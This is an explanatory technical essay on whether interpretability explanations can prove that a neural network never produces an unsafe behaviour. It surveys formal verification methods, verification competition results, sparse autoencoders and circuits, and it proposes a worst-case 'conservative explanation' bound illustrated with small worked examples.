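# Can an Interpretability Explanation Certify That a Model Lacks a Behaviour?

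## What it means to show that a behaviour is absent

A neural network's behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training rather than from rules a person wrote, and nobody can tell in advance everything it will do. Two research fields work on this problem. Neural network verification tries to prove statements about a network's outputs, drawing on formal methods, the mathematical techniques engineers use to prove that a chip or a piece of software meets its specification. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a trained network produces its outputs by examining its internal workings. Researchers from both fields are now studying whether an interpretability explanation could serve as proof that a model will never do a particular thing.

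One transcript of an insult proves that a chatbot can insult its users, but proving that it cannot requires establishing something about every conversation it could have, including those nobody has tried. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about ordinary software in 1972, when he observed that testing can reveal bugs but cannot establish that there are none. *Provably safe systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, likewise argues that passing AI evaluations, the tests that developers run on a model to look for problems, is necessary but not sufficient for safety.

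### Unsafe sets, domains and certificates

Before anyone can prove that a behaviour is absent, they have to write the behaviour down. In verification this means naming an unsafe set: the outputs, or the pairs of input and output, that count as the behaviour. It also means naming a domain, the set of inputs that the claim covers. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the standard form of the problem, which asks whether any input meets the input condition while its output meets the unsafe condition. With $f$ for the network, $D$ for the domain and $U$ for a set of unsafe outputs, absence is the statement

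$$\text{for every } x \in D: \quad f(x) \notin U.$$

A single $x$ in $D$ with $f(x) \in U$ refutes it, and that $x$ is a counterexample.

The rules of the field's annual contest reflect this asymmetry. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the organisers generally do not know the right answers beforehand. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must prove it by supplying a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on that input. There is no such quick check for a tool that reports that a property holds.

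For many behaviours that people worry about, the hard part is defining the unsafe set $U$. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems that come with quantitative safety guarantees, considers a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on facts about the world outside the chatbot, and people disagree about the edge cases of "harm", so $U$ may be badly defined, and no method of proof can correct that.

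The domain matters just as much, and it is easier to overlook. Suppose a programmer writes a calendar function that treats every fourth year as a leap year. On the domain 1901 to 2099 the function never produces a wrong date, and anyone can prove it by checking all 72,684 days. If the domain grows by a single year at either end, the claim is false, because neither 1900 nor 2100 is a leap year. The program is the same in both cases. (Dijkstra knew about this exception to his rule. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* recalls his remark that on a finite set of inputs, testing every one of them does prove absence.)

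Neural networks usually take continuous inputs, so nobody can check every input individually. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance and angle to another aircraft, and scores five possible advisories, such as "strong left". Engineers had earlier tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient because a faulty advisory could still occur between the tested points. They picked an input and asked whether any other input within a distance δ of it, in every coordinate, would change the advisory. At one such point, with δ = 0.05, their solver found a counterexample in 24 seconds. With δ = 0.025, it reported after 609 seconds that none exists. They monitored rounding errors but could not rule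 them out. Whether the advisory is stable around this point therefore depends on the radius.

Much smaller changes can matter too. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that broke the stated constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that a property can hold on the original domain and fail on the slightly larger one the tolerance creates, so two tools could return contradictory results and both be right. In 2026 the organisers dropped the tolerance on inputs.

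A certificate is a checkable argument that no input in the domain leads into the unsafe set. In *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) similarly define a claim as a region of inputs together with a condition on the output, and a certificate as a proof that the negation of the claim has no solution. They study edits that disable some of a network's neurons to remove a skill. In one network they built, tests on 40,401 grid points and 300 random inputs all indicated that the skill was gone. A solver then found an input on which the skill survived, in a band 0.0006 wide between neighbouring grid points.

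They built that example on purpose, but it illustrates a theorem. Any finite set of test points leaves a gap somewhere along an input coordinate $x$. Write $\rho(z) = \max(0, z)$, a function common in neural networks under the name ReLU. Three neurons can then add to the output the term

$$\beta\,[\rho(x - (c - w)) - 2\rho(x - c) + \rho(x - (c + w))].$$

This function is shaped like a tent. It rises from zero at $c - w$ to a peak of $\beta w$ at $c$, then returns to zero at $c + w$ and stays there. If the tent fits inside the gap, every test point misses it. Lowering the output by half the height of the peak leaves it positive only within $w/2$ of $c$, where the skill survives. Therefore, no finite, deterministic black-box test, meaning one that uses only inputs and outputs, can certify removal, even if it chooses each input based on earlier results. The theorem does not cover randomised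 testers or methods that look inside the network, as interpretability methods do.

### What interpretability researchers describe

A network computes in layers. A small one might have the form $f(x) = W_2\,\rho(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$. Training sets its weights and biases, the entries of $W_1$, $W_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$, which then stay the same for every input. Its activations are the intermediate values, here $\rho(W_1 x + b_1)$, with one number per neuron, and they change with the input. An absence claim therefore concerns one fixed set of weights and biases and every pattern of activations that inputs in the domain can produce. Running the network shows only the patterns for the inputs tested.

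A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, for instance that a text is about the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) treat features as directions. If two features are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, the activations contain $x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ here are the directions of the two features. They showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The networks do this by using directions that are almost at right angles, which causes some interference between features. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and settled on one that they admitted was slightly circular, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, still found no satisfying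 formal definition. Without one, it is hard to say what a complete list of features would be.

Superposition is also a leading explanation of why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is the most common tool for pulling these apart, and Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, survey 138 studies of it. It is a small extra network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary, in the hope that each entry matches one feature. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write it as

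$$\mathrm{SAE}(H) = W^{\mathrm{dec}}\,\phi(W^{\mathrm{enc}} H + b^{\mathrm{enc}}) + b^{\mathrm{dec}} \approx H,$$

where $H$ holds the activations and $\phi$ switches most of the entries off. For a question about absence, the sign to watch is the ≈. Researchers read their interpretation off the dictionary entries that are active, and those entries rebuild the activations only approximately, while the model computes with the original ones.

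A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers believe carries out a particular task. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. One circuit they found, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Two neurons in an early layer detect an opening quotation mark and whether it is single or double. A later attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text, then copies the type to the end of the string. To test each circuit, they replaced the activation of every node outside it with that node's average activation, a form of ablation, and the model still did the task.

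Another circuit from Gao and colleagues judges how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. Longer text dilutes the average, so the circuit should fail on long lists, and the full model did fail on them. The explanation's use in finding this counterexample is a real predictive success, but finding a counterexample is easier than showing that none exists.

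Causal abstraction starts with a simple algorithm that a person proposes. It maps each variable of the algorithm to some part of the network. If changing a variable changes the algorithm's result, then making the corresponding change inside the network must change its output in the same way. The usual test is the interchange intervention, in which a researcher runs the network on one input while pasting in activations recorded on another. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) shows why correlation is not enough. One internal bit tracked the quantity it was supposed to represent on 99.0% of the images, so it would have passed a test with a probe, which is a classifier that learns to read a quantity off the activations. However, flipping the bit changed nothing, because the network's output never depended on it.

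### Why people want absence claims from interpretability

Many worries about advanced AI concern things a model might do but has not yet been seen to do. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, attributes much of the problem to developers not understanding their models' internal mechanisms. He argues that they therefore cannot meaningfully predict harmful actions that nobody intended, and so "struggle to rule them out". He also gives the example of jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Developers can currently learn that a jailbreak exists only by finding it, but if they could look inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. Elhage and colleagues expressed a similar hope in 2022, that listing every feature of a model might give researchers confidence that it would never do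 certain things.

"All" and "never" are claims about a whole domain. Amodei then sets more modest goals. He wants a "brain scan" with a high probability of identifying a wide range of problems, and he gives Anthropic's target for 2027 as interpretability that can "reliably detect most model problems". Such a scan would be very useful, but the value of a clean result depends on how often the scan misses problems. On Amodei's figures, that rate could be high. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and he thought that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so the features found would be about 3% of the total.

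### Proof, low probability and failed search

People use "ruled out" for at least three different results. In the strict sense, it means a proof that no input in the domain leads to an unsafe output, whether the input arises by chance or an attacker chooses it. Verifiers mostly prove this by overapproximation, which means computing a set that contains every output the network can produce from those inputs and checking that nothing in the set is unsafe. The proof does not cover inputs outside the domain.

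A low estimated probability is a weaker result than a proof that the behaviour is absent, and it always refers to some distribution of inputs. Uddin and colleagues searched for hidden survivors in ordinarily trained networks and found three among those with four or five inputs. Two million random samples failed to hit the surviving region, which puts its share of the domain below 1.5 in a million with 95% confidence. That estimate is sound, but the solver had shown that the skill was still there, and an attacker does not sample at random. Even a one-in-a-million behaviour will occur about a thousand times a day in a system that handles a billion requests daily. Reasoning from the weights can replace the sampling, but the result is still an estimate unless someone proves a bound on its error. A proved upper bound on the probability of failure is stronger. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* puts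 it at level 9 on a scale of verifiers from 0 to 10, where level 10 adds only that humans can read and check the proof.

When a search for a behaviour finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how good the search was. Ad hoc testing is at level 1 of that scale, and automated attacks that use the model's internal states reach level 5. Even a successful attack shows only one bad input and cannot rule out a worse one, as Ladner and Althoff note. At VNN-COMP, a tool that finds neither a counterexample nor a proof can only return "unknown", which scores zero. Reporting that the property holds would earn 10 points if right and lose 150 if wrong.

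## How formal methods rule behaviour out

To overapproximate what a network can do, a verifier needs a compact description of an infinite set and rules for updating that description at each step of a computation. *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) presents a general theory of how to do this for computer programs, and neural network verifiers now apply it to networks.

### Abstract states

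The rule of signs from school arithmetic is a small example. We know that −38 × 12 is negative without multiplying, because a negative number times a positive one is always negative. "Negative" here is an abstract state that stands for a set of concrete values, all the numbers below zero. The rule can't determine the sign of −38 + 12, because a negative number plus a positive one can be negative, zero or positive. The only safe answer is the abstract state "any number".

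Write $\gamma(a)$ for the set of concrete values that an abstract state $a$ stands for. Let $f$ be one step of a computation and $f^\#$ the rule that replaces it on abstract states. The rule is sound if, for every abstract state $a$,

$$\{f(x) : x \in \gamma(a)\} \subseteq \gamma(f^\#(a)).$$

A rule is sound if its abstract result contains everything the real step could produce, though it may contain more. Sound rules can be chained, because if the first result contains every possible intermediate value, the second contains every possible final value. The rule for each kind of step therefore has to be proved only once. If the last set does not overlap the unsafe set $U$, no input in the domain leads into $U$.

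Programs also have loops, and following one exactly might never end. Cousot and Cousot gave approximation methods that still finish in a finite number of steps. An ordinary feed-forward network has no loops, so one pass through its layers is enough.

### A network with two inputs

Take inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and the network

$$h_1 = \rho(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \rho(x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2,$$

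where $\rho$ is the ReLU function from before. At most one of the hidden neurons can be positive, so $y$ is simply the distance $|x_1 - x_2|$, which never exceeds 1. Suppose someone wants to prove the weaker claim that $y$ is never above 1.5.

The simplest abstract state is an interval for each variable. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, so $h_1$ lies in $[0, 1]$, and so does $h_2$. Adding the two intervals puts $y$ in $[0, 2]$. Every step is sound, so 2 is a correct upper bound, but it is too loose to prove the claim. $y$ can't equal 2, because $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$ would both have to be 1. The intervals record the range of each neuron but not the fact that both neurons depend on the same difference with opposite signs.

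A linear relaxation can keep that fact. Write $d = x_1 - x_2$. Between −1 and 1, the graph of $\rho(d)$ never rises above the straight line that joins its endpoints, which is $(d+1)/2$. In the same way $\rho(-d) \le (1-d)/2$. Therefore

$$y \;\le\; \frac{d+1}{2} + \frac{1-d}{2} \;=\; 1.$$

The $d$ cancels, which proves the claim and happens to give the exact maximum.

Many verifiers get this cancellation from zonotopes. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as a list of linear expressions that share generators, which are variables that range over $[-1, 1]$. Here $x_1 = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\varepsilon_1$ and $x_2 = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\varepsilon_2$. If a neuron's input could have either sign, the verifier approximates its output with a straight line and adds a new generator to cover the error. This gives $h_1 = \tfrac12 d + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14\varepsilon_3$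 and $h_2 = -\tfrac12 d + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14\varepsilon_4$. The $d$ terms cancel in the sum, leaving $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14\varepsilon_3 + \tfrac14\varepsilon_4$, which ranges over exactly $[0, 1]$.

### False alarms, completeness and the price of tightness

A tool that used only intervals might raise a false alarm by warning that this network could exceed 1.5. *Abstract Interpretation*, Patrick Cousot's introduction to the subject, traces false alarms to incomplete abstractions. A method is complete, in the logical sense, if it proves every property that holds, so an incomplete method may fail to prove that a behaviour is absent even when it is. Unsoundness is much worse for anyone certifying absence, because an unsound method can approve a network that has the behaviour.

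Cousot adds that no tool can be complete for programs in general, because the problem is undecidable. ReLU networks are simpler. Hadad and colleagues note that a verifier can find an exact solution when the network and the constraints are all piecewise linear, although in practice people often relax the problem for speed.

The linear relaxation is incomplete too. Suppose $d$ is the same but the output is now $y = \rho(d) - 2\rho(d - \tfrac12)$. The maximum of $y$ is ½, at $d = \tfrac12$, so "never above 0.6" is true. But the relaxation allows $y = \tfrac34$ at that point, because the line over the first neuron allows ¾ and the second neuron can be 0. The relaxation therefore cannot prove the claim, and no other choice of straight lines for the separate neurons lowers the ¾ maximum.

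Tighter bounds take more work. An interval takes two numbers per neuron, whereas a zonotope also needs a coefficient for each generator, and the number of generators grows as the network gets deeper. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) mentions heuristics that limit this number, which makes the analysis faster but less precise. According to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the same trade-off applies to proofs in general. Checking every input gives the tightest bound but the longest proof. A shorter proof has a looser bound because it must allow for the worst case of every interaction between parts of the network, including those incidental to the behaviour.

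The tightness of a bound also depends on how the network is written, not only on what it computes. One benchmark at VNN-COMP 2026, the verification contest, rewrites existing networks so that they compute the same function but are harder to verify. The two best tools still solved all 120 instances, and the third-placed tool solved 94.

### Proving that a bug exists

Underapproximation works the other way round, including only states the program can reach. Peter O'Hearn's *Incorrectness Logic* (2019) formalises it. A traditional correctness proof shows that a program started in a state from $P$ can only end in a state from $Q$, so $Q$ contains everything reachable. O'Hearn's logic instead requires every state in $Q$ to be reachable from some state in $P$, so any bug in $Q$ is real. An analyst can also leave out any of the execution paths and still be right about the rest, but proving that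 a behaviour is absent requires accounting for every path.

When $x_2 = 0$ in the first network above, $y = x_1$, so the output takes every value in $[0, 1]$. Checking this one edge of the input square therefore proves that the output can reach 0.9. If the analyst had checked the edge only up to $x_1 = 0.8$, they would have found $[0, 0.8]$. That is a valid underapproximation, but anyone who read it as an upper bound would wrongly conclude that the output never reaches 0.9.

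SobolBox, an entrant at VNN-COMP 2026, used underapproximations in this way. It samples a network's inputs, refines the most extreme outputs by optimisation, and reports that a property holds if the resulting range contains no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". Ladner and colleagues report that it solved all 60 instances about a controller for taxiing aircraft. On a set of image generators, they report that it got 19 instances right but received two penalties for incorrect results, for a score of −110 points on that set.

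### How the verifiers work

A ReLU neuron is either off, with output 0, or on, in which case it passes its input through unchanged. For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network is linear, and linear programming can settle whether an unsafe output is possible. The first example has four such patterns. If only $h_1$ is on, $y = d$, which is at most 1. If only $h_2$ is on, $y = -d$, also at most 1. The other two patterns force $d = 0$, so the four cases together prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.

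The number of on/off patterns doubles with every neuron. Each network in the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance system has 300 neurons, and so up to about $2 \times 10^{90}$ patterns. Reluplex, the exact solver that Katz, Barrett and colleagues built in 2017, avoids checking them one at a time. It first solves the linear constraints while ignoring the ReLU rule, then repairs neurons whose values break the rule. It splits a neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case only if that neuron keeps needing repair. A single contradiction often rules out a huge number of patterns at once.

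α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP 2026, combines bounds that take little compute with the same kind of splitting, a method called branch and bound. It uses a graphics processor to compute linear bounds on the output for the entire network, much like the $(d+1)/2$ above. If these bounds prove the property, it stops. Otherwise it picks a neuron whose sign is uncertain, divides the problem into the two cases, and computes new bounds for each. Hadad and colleagues also use α,β-CROWN to compare circuits with the networks they came from.

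The α refers to the slope of the line $\alpha z$, which lies on or below $\rho(z)$ for any α between 0 and 1. The tool adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to get the best final bound. The β refers to multipliers that bring the information from each split into the bounds.

One split is enough for the example on which the relaxation failed. If the first neuron is off, then $d \le 0$ and $y = 0$. If it is on, $\rho(d)$ is exactly $d$, and a lower line with slope ½ for the second neuron gives

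$$y \;\le\; d - 2 \cdot \tfrac12\left(d - \tfrac12\right) \;=\; \tfrac12.$$

The bound has dropped from ¾ to the true maximum of ½.

The contest gives some idea of how much this extra work helps. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered a deliberately minimal tool called SuperSimple, which looks for a counterexample with a standard gradient attack and then tries linear bounds once, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, close to α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but proved only 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. Part of the gap is because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, but we would expect this pattern if finding bad inputs is much easier than proving there are none.

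### What they can verify now

In the contest's main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances, where "solved" means that it found either a proof or a counterexample. Tools have improved greatly on older problems. When researchers first tried the ten ACAS Xu properties, some instances took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds each. The table gives a selection of α,β-CROWN's results.

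| Network | Parameters | Inputs covered by each claim | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | A whole bounded state space, 2–6 dimensions | 12 of 12 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | A box around rewordings of one sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | One image, each pixel value changed by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
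| Image classifier for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | Small changes to one image | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | One image, with changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is about 1,800 times the size of the larger vision transformer, yet the tool solved every VGG16 instance. The kind of computation, how far the inputs may vary, and how the developers trained the network matter more. The transformer benchmark is also harder than a random sample of images, since its creators removed images that a simple method could verify.

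The benchmark also excludes images with known counterexamples, which makes one result hard to interpret. A tool called ACT reported that all 200 transformer properties hold, far more than any other tool reported. With so few counterexamples in the set, incorrect "holds" answers would probably go undetected, and ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but the networks become less accurate. Kaulen did this for a set of image classifiers. One classifies 83.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and the verifier α,β-CROWN proved that its answer was correct and stable under changes of 2/255 for 66.0% of the test images. For a similar network with changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Kaulen ran 10,000 checks on each of six networks, and 2,994 of the 60,000 checks were still unresolved after 1,000 seconds.

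### One neighbourhood or the whole domain

Most of the claims in that table are about local robustness. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) states the problem in the usual way, for one input $x$ and one radius ε. For a classifier, the claim is that every $x'$ within ε of $x$ gets the same label as $x$. A proof for one photograph of a stop sign gives no guarantee about another photograph, and it doesn't show that the label is right.

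An absence claim usually needs to be global, covering the whole domain in which the system will operate. The control tasks in the table come closest to this. Each network is supposed to certify that a controller keeps some system within safe limits, and the verifier has to check this for every state in a bounded region. Half of the 12 instances had counterexamples. The networks are tiny, with at most six inputs, and someone had already defined "safe" precisely.

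A definition of global robustness has to exempt some inputs, such as those on which the network has low confidence. If it required any two inputs within ε of each other to get the same label, no classifier that gives more than one label on a connected domain could satisfy it, because inputs on either side of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close. The verifier must also follow two runs of the network at once, and *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* adapts zonotopes to this kind of problem. Monotonicity, the claim that a larger input never gives a smaller output, also compares two runs. All 50 monotonicity instances for ACAS Xu in VNN-COMP 2026 had counterexamples.

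Language adds another problem, because a domain of sentences is not a continuous region. The sentence classifiers in the table address two safety concerns, chatbots that should disclose that they are not human and chatbots that might give harmful medical advice. The classifiers' developers generated rewordings of each sentence, used a language model to turn them into points in a 30-dimensional space, and drew the smallest box around those points. The verifier checks every point in the box, but only for the small classifier that comes after the language model. Of the 1,080 boxes, 662 contained a counterexample. Some of these may be false alarms of a new kind, because a point in the box need not correspond to any sentence. A box that passes the check also gives no guarantee about rewordings that fall outside it.

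### Whether to believe a verifier

Even when a method has been proved sound, the program that implements it can have bugs. At VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 tools had at least one incorrect result, counting missing counterexamples. One tool had 955 incorrect results, the most of any, which its developer attributed to a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. α,β-CROWN had one, on a benchmark whose creators hide counterexamples that standard attacks tend to miss. The second-placed tool, vibecheck, had none, even though its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

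Rounding is another weakness. Many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, but networks run in finite precision. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a verdict very close to the boundary can therefore depend on the software that runs the network. They would eventually like to require every tool to produce a proof whenever it reports that a property holds. The verdict would be a certificate in the full sense only with such a proof, which someone else could check without trusting the tool.

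### Transformers

Language models are transformers, and their attention layers are hard to bound. An attention layer computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ all depend on the input. The layer therefore multiplies uncertain quantities together, and the softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that sum to 1, is not piecewise linear.

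Treating related values as independent causes problems here, as it did in the two-input network. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three attention weights that lie in $[0.5, 0.7]$, $[0.3, 0.5]$ and $[0.2, 0.4]$. The intervals alone allow the second weight to equal the first. But the weights must sum to 1, which is possible only if they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the first is always the largest. The paper's method carries this constraint through the network and keeps the products in $QK^{\mathsf T}$ as products. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) also tightens the softmax step by finding the exact optimum of one subproblem, but this does not make the verification of a whole transformer exact.

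Zhang and colleagues applied their method to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. They took 50 inputs, allowed every coordinate of every token's embedding to change by up to 0.002, and asked whether the predicted next token could change. They could certify that the prediction was stable for 45 inputs when they considered only the 20 most likely tokens as alternatives, but for only 20 inputs when they considered the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

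Zhang and colleagues report that a change of 0.002 is at most 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the certified region around a sentence contains no other sentence. The results are also not quite proofs, because the method approximates several layers by a linear function and estimates the error from samples, multiplied by a safety factor, rather than proving a bound on it. Zhang and colleagues still call all their certified results sound, and attacks on 450 combinations of input and radius found no counterexample. They also have a proved bound on the error, but on a small test transformer it was at least 75 times larger than the sampled estimate.

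Ladner and Althoff conclude that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model. Verifiers can enclose the output of each layer, but the enclosures soon become too loose to be useful. Ladner and Althoff suggest verifying each block of layers separately, on its own box of possible inputs, and then showing that every output of one block falls inside the box for the next. If all the boxes fit together, the proof covers the whole model. So far they don't fit, and at layer 6 of GPT-2 the set they used was five times too small.

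## What would make an explanation conservative

Verifiers can't yet handle a whole language model, so researchers could try verifying a simpler explanation of how the model works. That might be enough if someone also proves how far the model can depart from the explanation.

### The transfer rule

Write $f(x)$ for the model's output and $g(x)$ for the output that the explanation predicts. The remainder is whatever the explanation leaves out or gets wrong, and it shows up in the output as the difference $f(x) - g(x)$. Let $D$ be the domain and $U$ the unsafe set, and suppose that for some number $\delta$

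$$\|f(x) - g(x)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } x \in D,$$
$$\|g(x) - u\| > \delta \quad \text{for every } x \in D \text{ and every } u \in U.$$

Then the model never enters $U$. If $f(x)$ were in $U$ for some $x$ in $D$, the second condition with $u = f(x)$ would give $\|g(x) - f(x)\| > \delta$, which contradicts the first condition.

A conservative explanation is an explanation with a proved bound $\delta$, over the whole domain, on its remainder, the difference between the model's output and the explanation's prediction. Together they form an overapproximation, because the set of outputs within $\delta$ of the predictions contains every output the model produces on the domain and possibly many that it never produces. If the unsafe set consists of input-output pairs, the same argument applies to each input separately, and $\delta$ can vary with the input.

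The rule concerns only how closely the explanation's outputs match the model's, so the explanation need not describe the model's internal steps correctly. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where explanation and model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps match too. Setting $g = f$ satisfies the first condition with $\delta = 0$, but then verifying $g$ is as hard as verifying the model. A constant $g$ is trivial to verify, but its $\delta$ will usually be too large. A useful explanation has to be easier to verify than the model and still have a small enough $\delta$. The hope for interpretability is that understanding the model's steps helps people find one.

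Engineers have used the rule with a $g$ that explains nothing. In *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, Xiang and Shao (2022) took 27 of the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which each have six hidden layers of 50 neurons. They trained a smaller network, with two hidden layers of 10 neurons, to replace each one. For each pair, they found $\delta$ by joining the two networks into one that outputs their difference and computing a set containing every possible output. They then enlarged the unsafe set by $\delta$ and checked only the smaller network.

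Xiang and Shao certified 18 of the 27 networks this way. The other nine were "uncertain", and checks on the original networks showed that three were unsafe and six were safe. The six safe networks were not certified because their bounds were too large. Each had a $\delta$ of at least 0.0369, while no certified network had a $\delta$ above 0.0254. Failing to get a certificate this way is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour exists.

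### A model with a rare trigger

Take two inputs, each drawn uniformly from $[0, 1]$, and the model

$$f(x_1, x_2) = |x_1 - x_2| + \rho\big(1000(x_1 + x_2 - 1.999)\big),$$

where $\rho$ is ReLU. Suppose someone studies this model and concludes that it outputs the difference between its inputs, so $g = |x_1 - x_2|$. The second term is zero unless the inputs sum to more than 1.999, which happens for one input in two million.

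At $(1, 1)$ the model outputs 1 and the explanation gives 0, yet the explanation is almost perfect by the usual measure, the share of variance explained. Its mean squared error is $10^{-6}/12$ and the variance of the output is about $1/18$, so it leaves about 1.5 millionths of the variance unexplained.

Now suppose we want to rule out outputs above 0.5 when the inputs differ by less than 0.1. The model produces such outputs only in a triangle at the corner $(1,1)$, which covers an eighth of a millionth of the square. A million random tests have about a 12% chance ($1 - e^{-0.125}$) of hitting the triangle at least once.

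The transfer rule handles the case correctly. The inputs can't sum to more than 2, so the remainder is at most $1000 \times 0.001 = 1$. When the inputs differ by less than 0.1, the explanation's output is below 0.1, so the model's output is at most 1.1. That bound is above 0.5, so the rule gives no certificate. If the weight were 100 instead of 1000, the remainder would be at most 0.1 and the bound would be 0.2, so the rule would give a certificate. The same explanation fits both models, which differ on only one input in two million.

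With a weight of 450, the rule gives an overly cautious ceiling of 0.55, since the output on these inputs never exceeds 0.45. The remainder is large only near the corner, where the inputs are almost equal, but the rule uses a single $\delta$ for the whole domain. Splitting the domain gives a tighter bound. Where the inputs sum to more than 1.999, they differ by less than 0.001, so the ceiling is 0.451. Everywhere else the remainder is zero and the ceiling is 0.1. Branch and bound uses the same technique, and a verifier can choose where to split if it knows where the trigger is.

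### Average error and worst-case error

The variance figure fails in this example because it is an average. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) defines the expected error of an explanation as its average disagreement with the model over some distribution of inputs, and the worst-case error as the largest disagreement on any input. The expected error can never exceed the worst-case error, so a guarantee about the worst case also covers the average, but a small average error does not rule out a large error on some input.

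The two can even rank explanations in opposite orders. If a ripple replaces the trigger, so that the model outputs $|x_1 - x_2| + 0.2\sin(50x_1)$, the same explanation leaves about 27% of the variance unexplained, which is a poor score. But the ripple never exceeds 0.2, so the output stays below 0.3 for inputs that differ by less than 0.1, and the certificate holds.

On a finite domain, the average error gives a worst-case bound, because with $N$ equally likely inputs the largest error is at most $N$ times the average. But for ten-token texts from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, $N$ is around $10^{47}$, so the average error would have to be about $10^{47}$ times smaller than the largest error we could tolerate. On a continuous domain, the average gives no worst-case bound unless something limits how steeply the remainder can rise.

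Most scores in interpretability are averages. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) measures the faithfulness of a circuit as a ratio of two averages over a dataset, one for the circuit and one for the full model. Because the averaging comes before the comparison, errors in opposite directions cancel. A circuit whose score is too high by 1 on half the inputs and too low by 1 on the other half would get a perfect faithfulness ratio while being wrong on every input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also warns that aggregate faithfulness can hide failures on individual inputs.

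*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) instead looks for the inputs on which three published circuits differ most from the full model. This is a much better test of a circuit, but the worst error found is only a lower bound on $\delta$, and the transfer rule needs an upper bound. Ladner and Althoff compute both bounds for sparse autoencoders, using attacks for the lower and a verifier for the upper.

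The theory of causal abstraction allows a worst-case standard. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) leaves open how to measure similarity, which distribution of interventions to test, and which summary statistic to report. Someone who wanted a certificate could report the maximum over every input in the domain. The paper suggests that some domains may need a perfectly faithful interpretation for safety.

People usually want other things from an explanation. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) collect the virtues of a good explanation from the philosophy of science, including simplicity, falsifiability and success on new data. They define accuracy as the probability of the observed data given the explanation, which puts no limit on errors outside that data. They also follow Karl Popper in holding that explanatory theories can be falsified but never proved true. This is reasonable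 for theories about nature, but the weights of a trained network are all known, so a claim about its outputs on a stated domain is a mathematical statement and can have a proof. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do consider compact proofs, which use an interpretation to prove facts about a model, a promising approach.

### What else the bound needs

A conservative explanation must first give a worst-case bound. That bound must also cover the whole domain, still hold after later layers, refer to the model's actual weights, and take less computation to check than testing every input.

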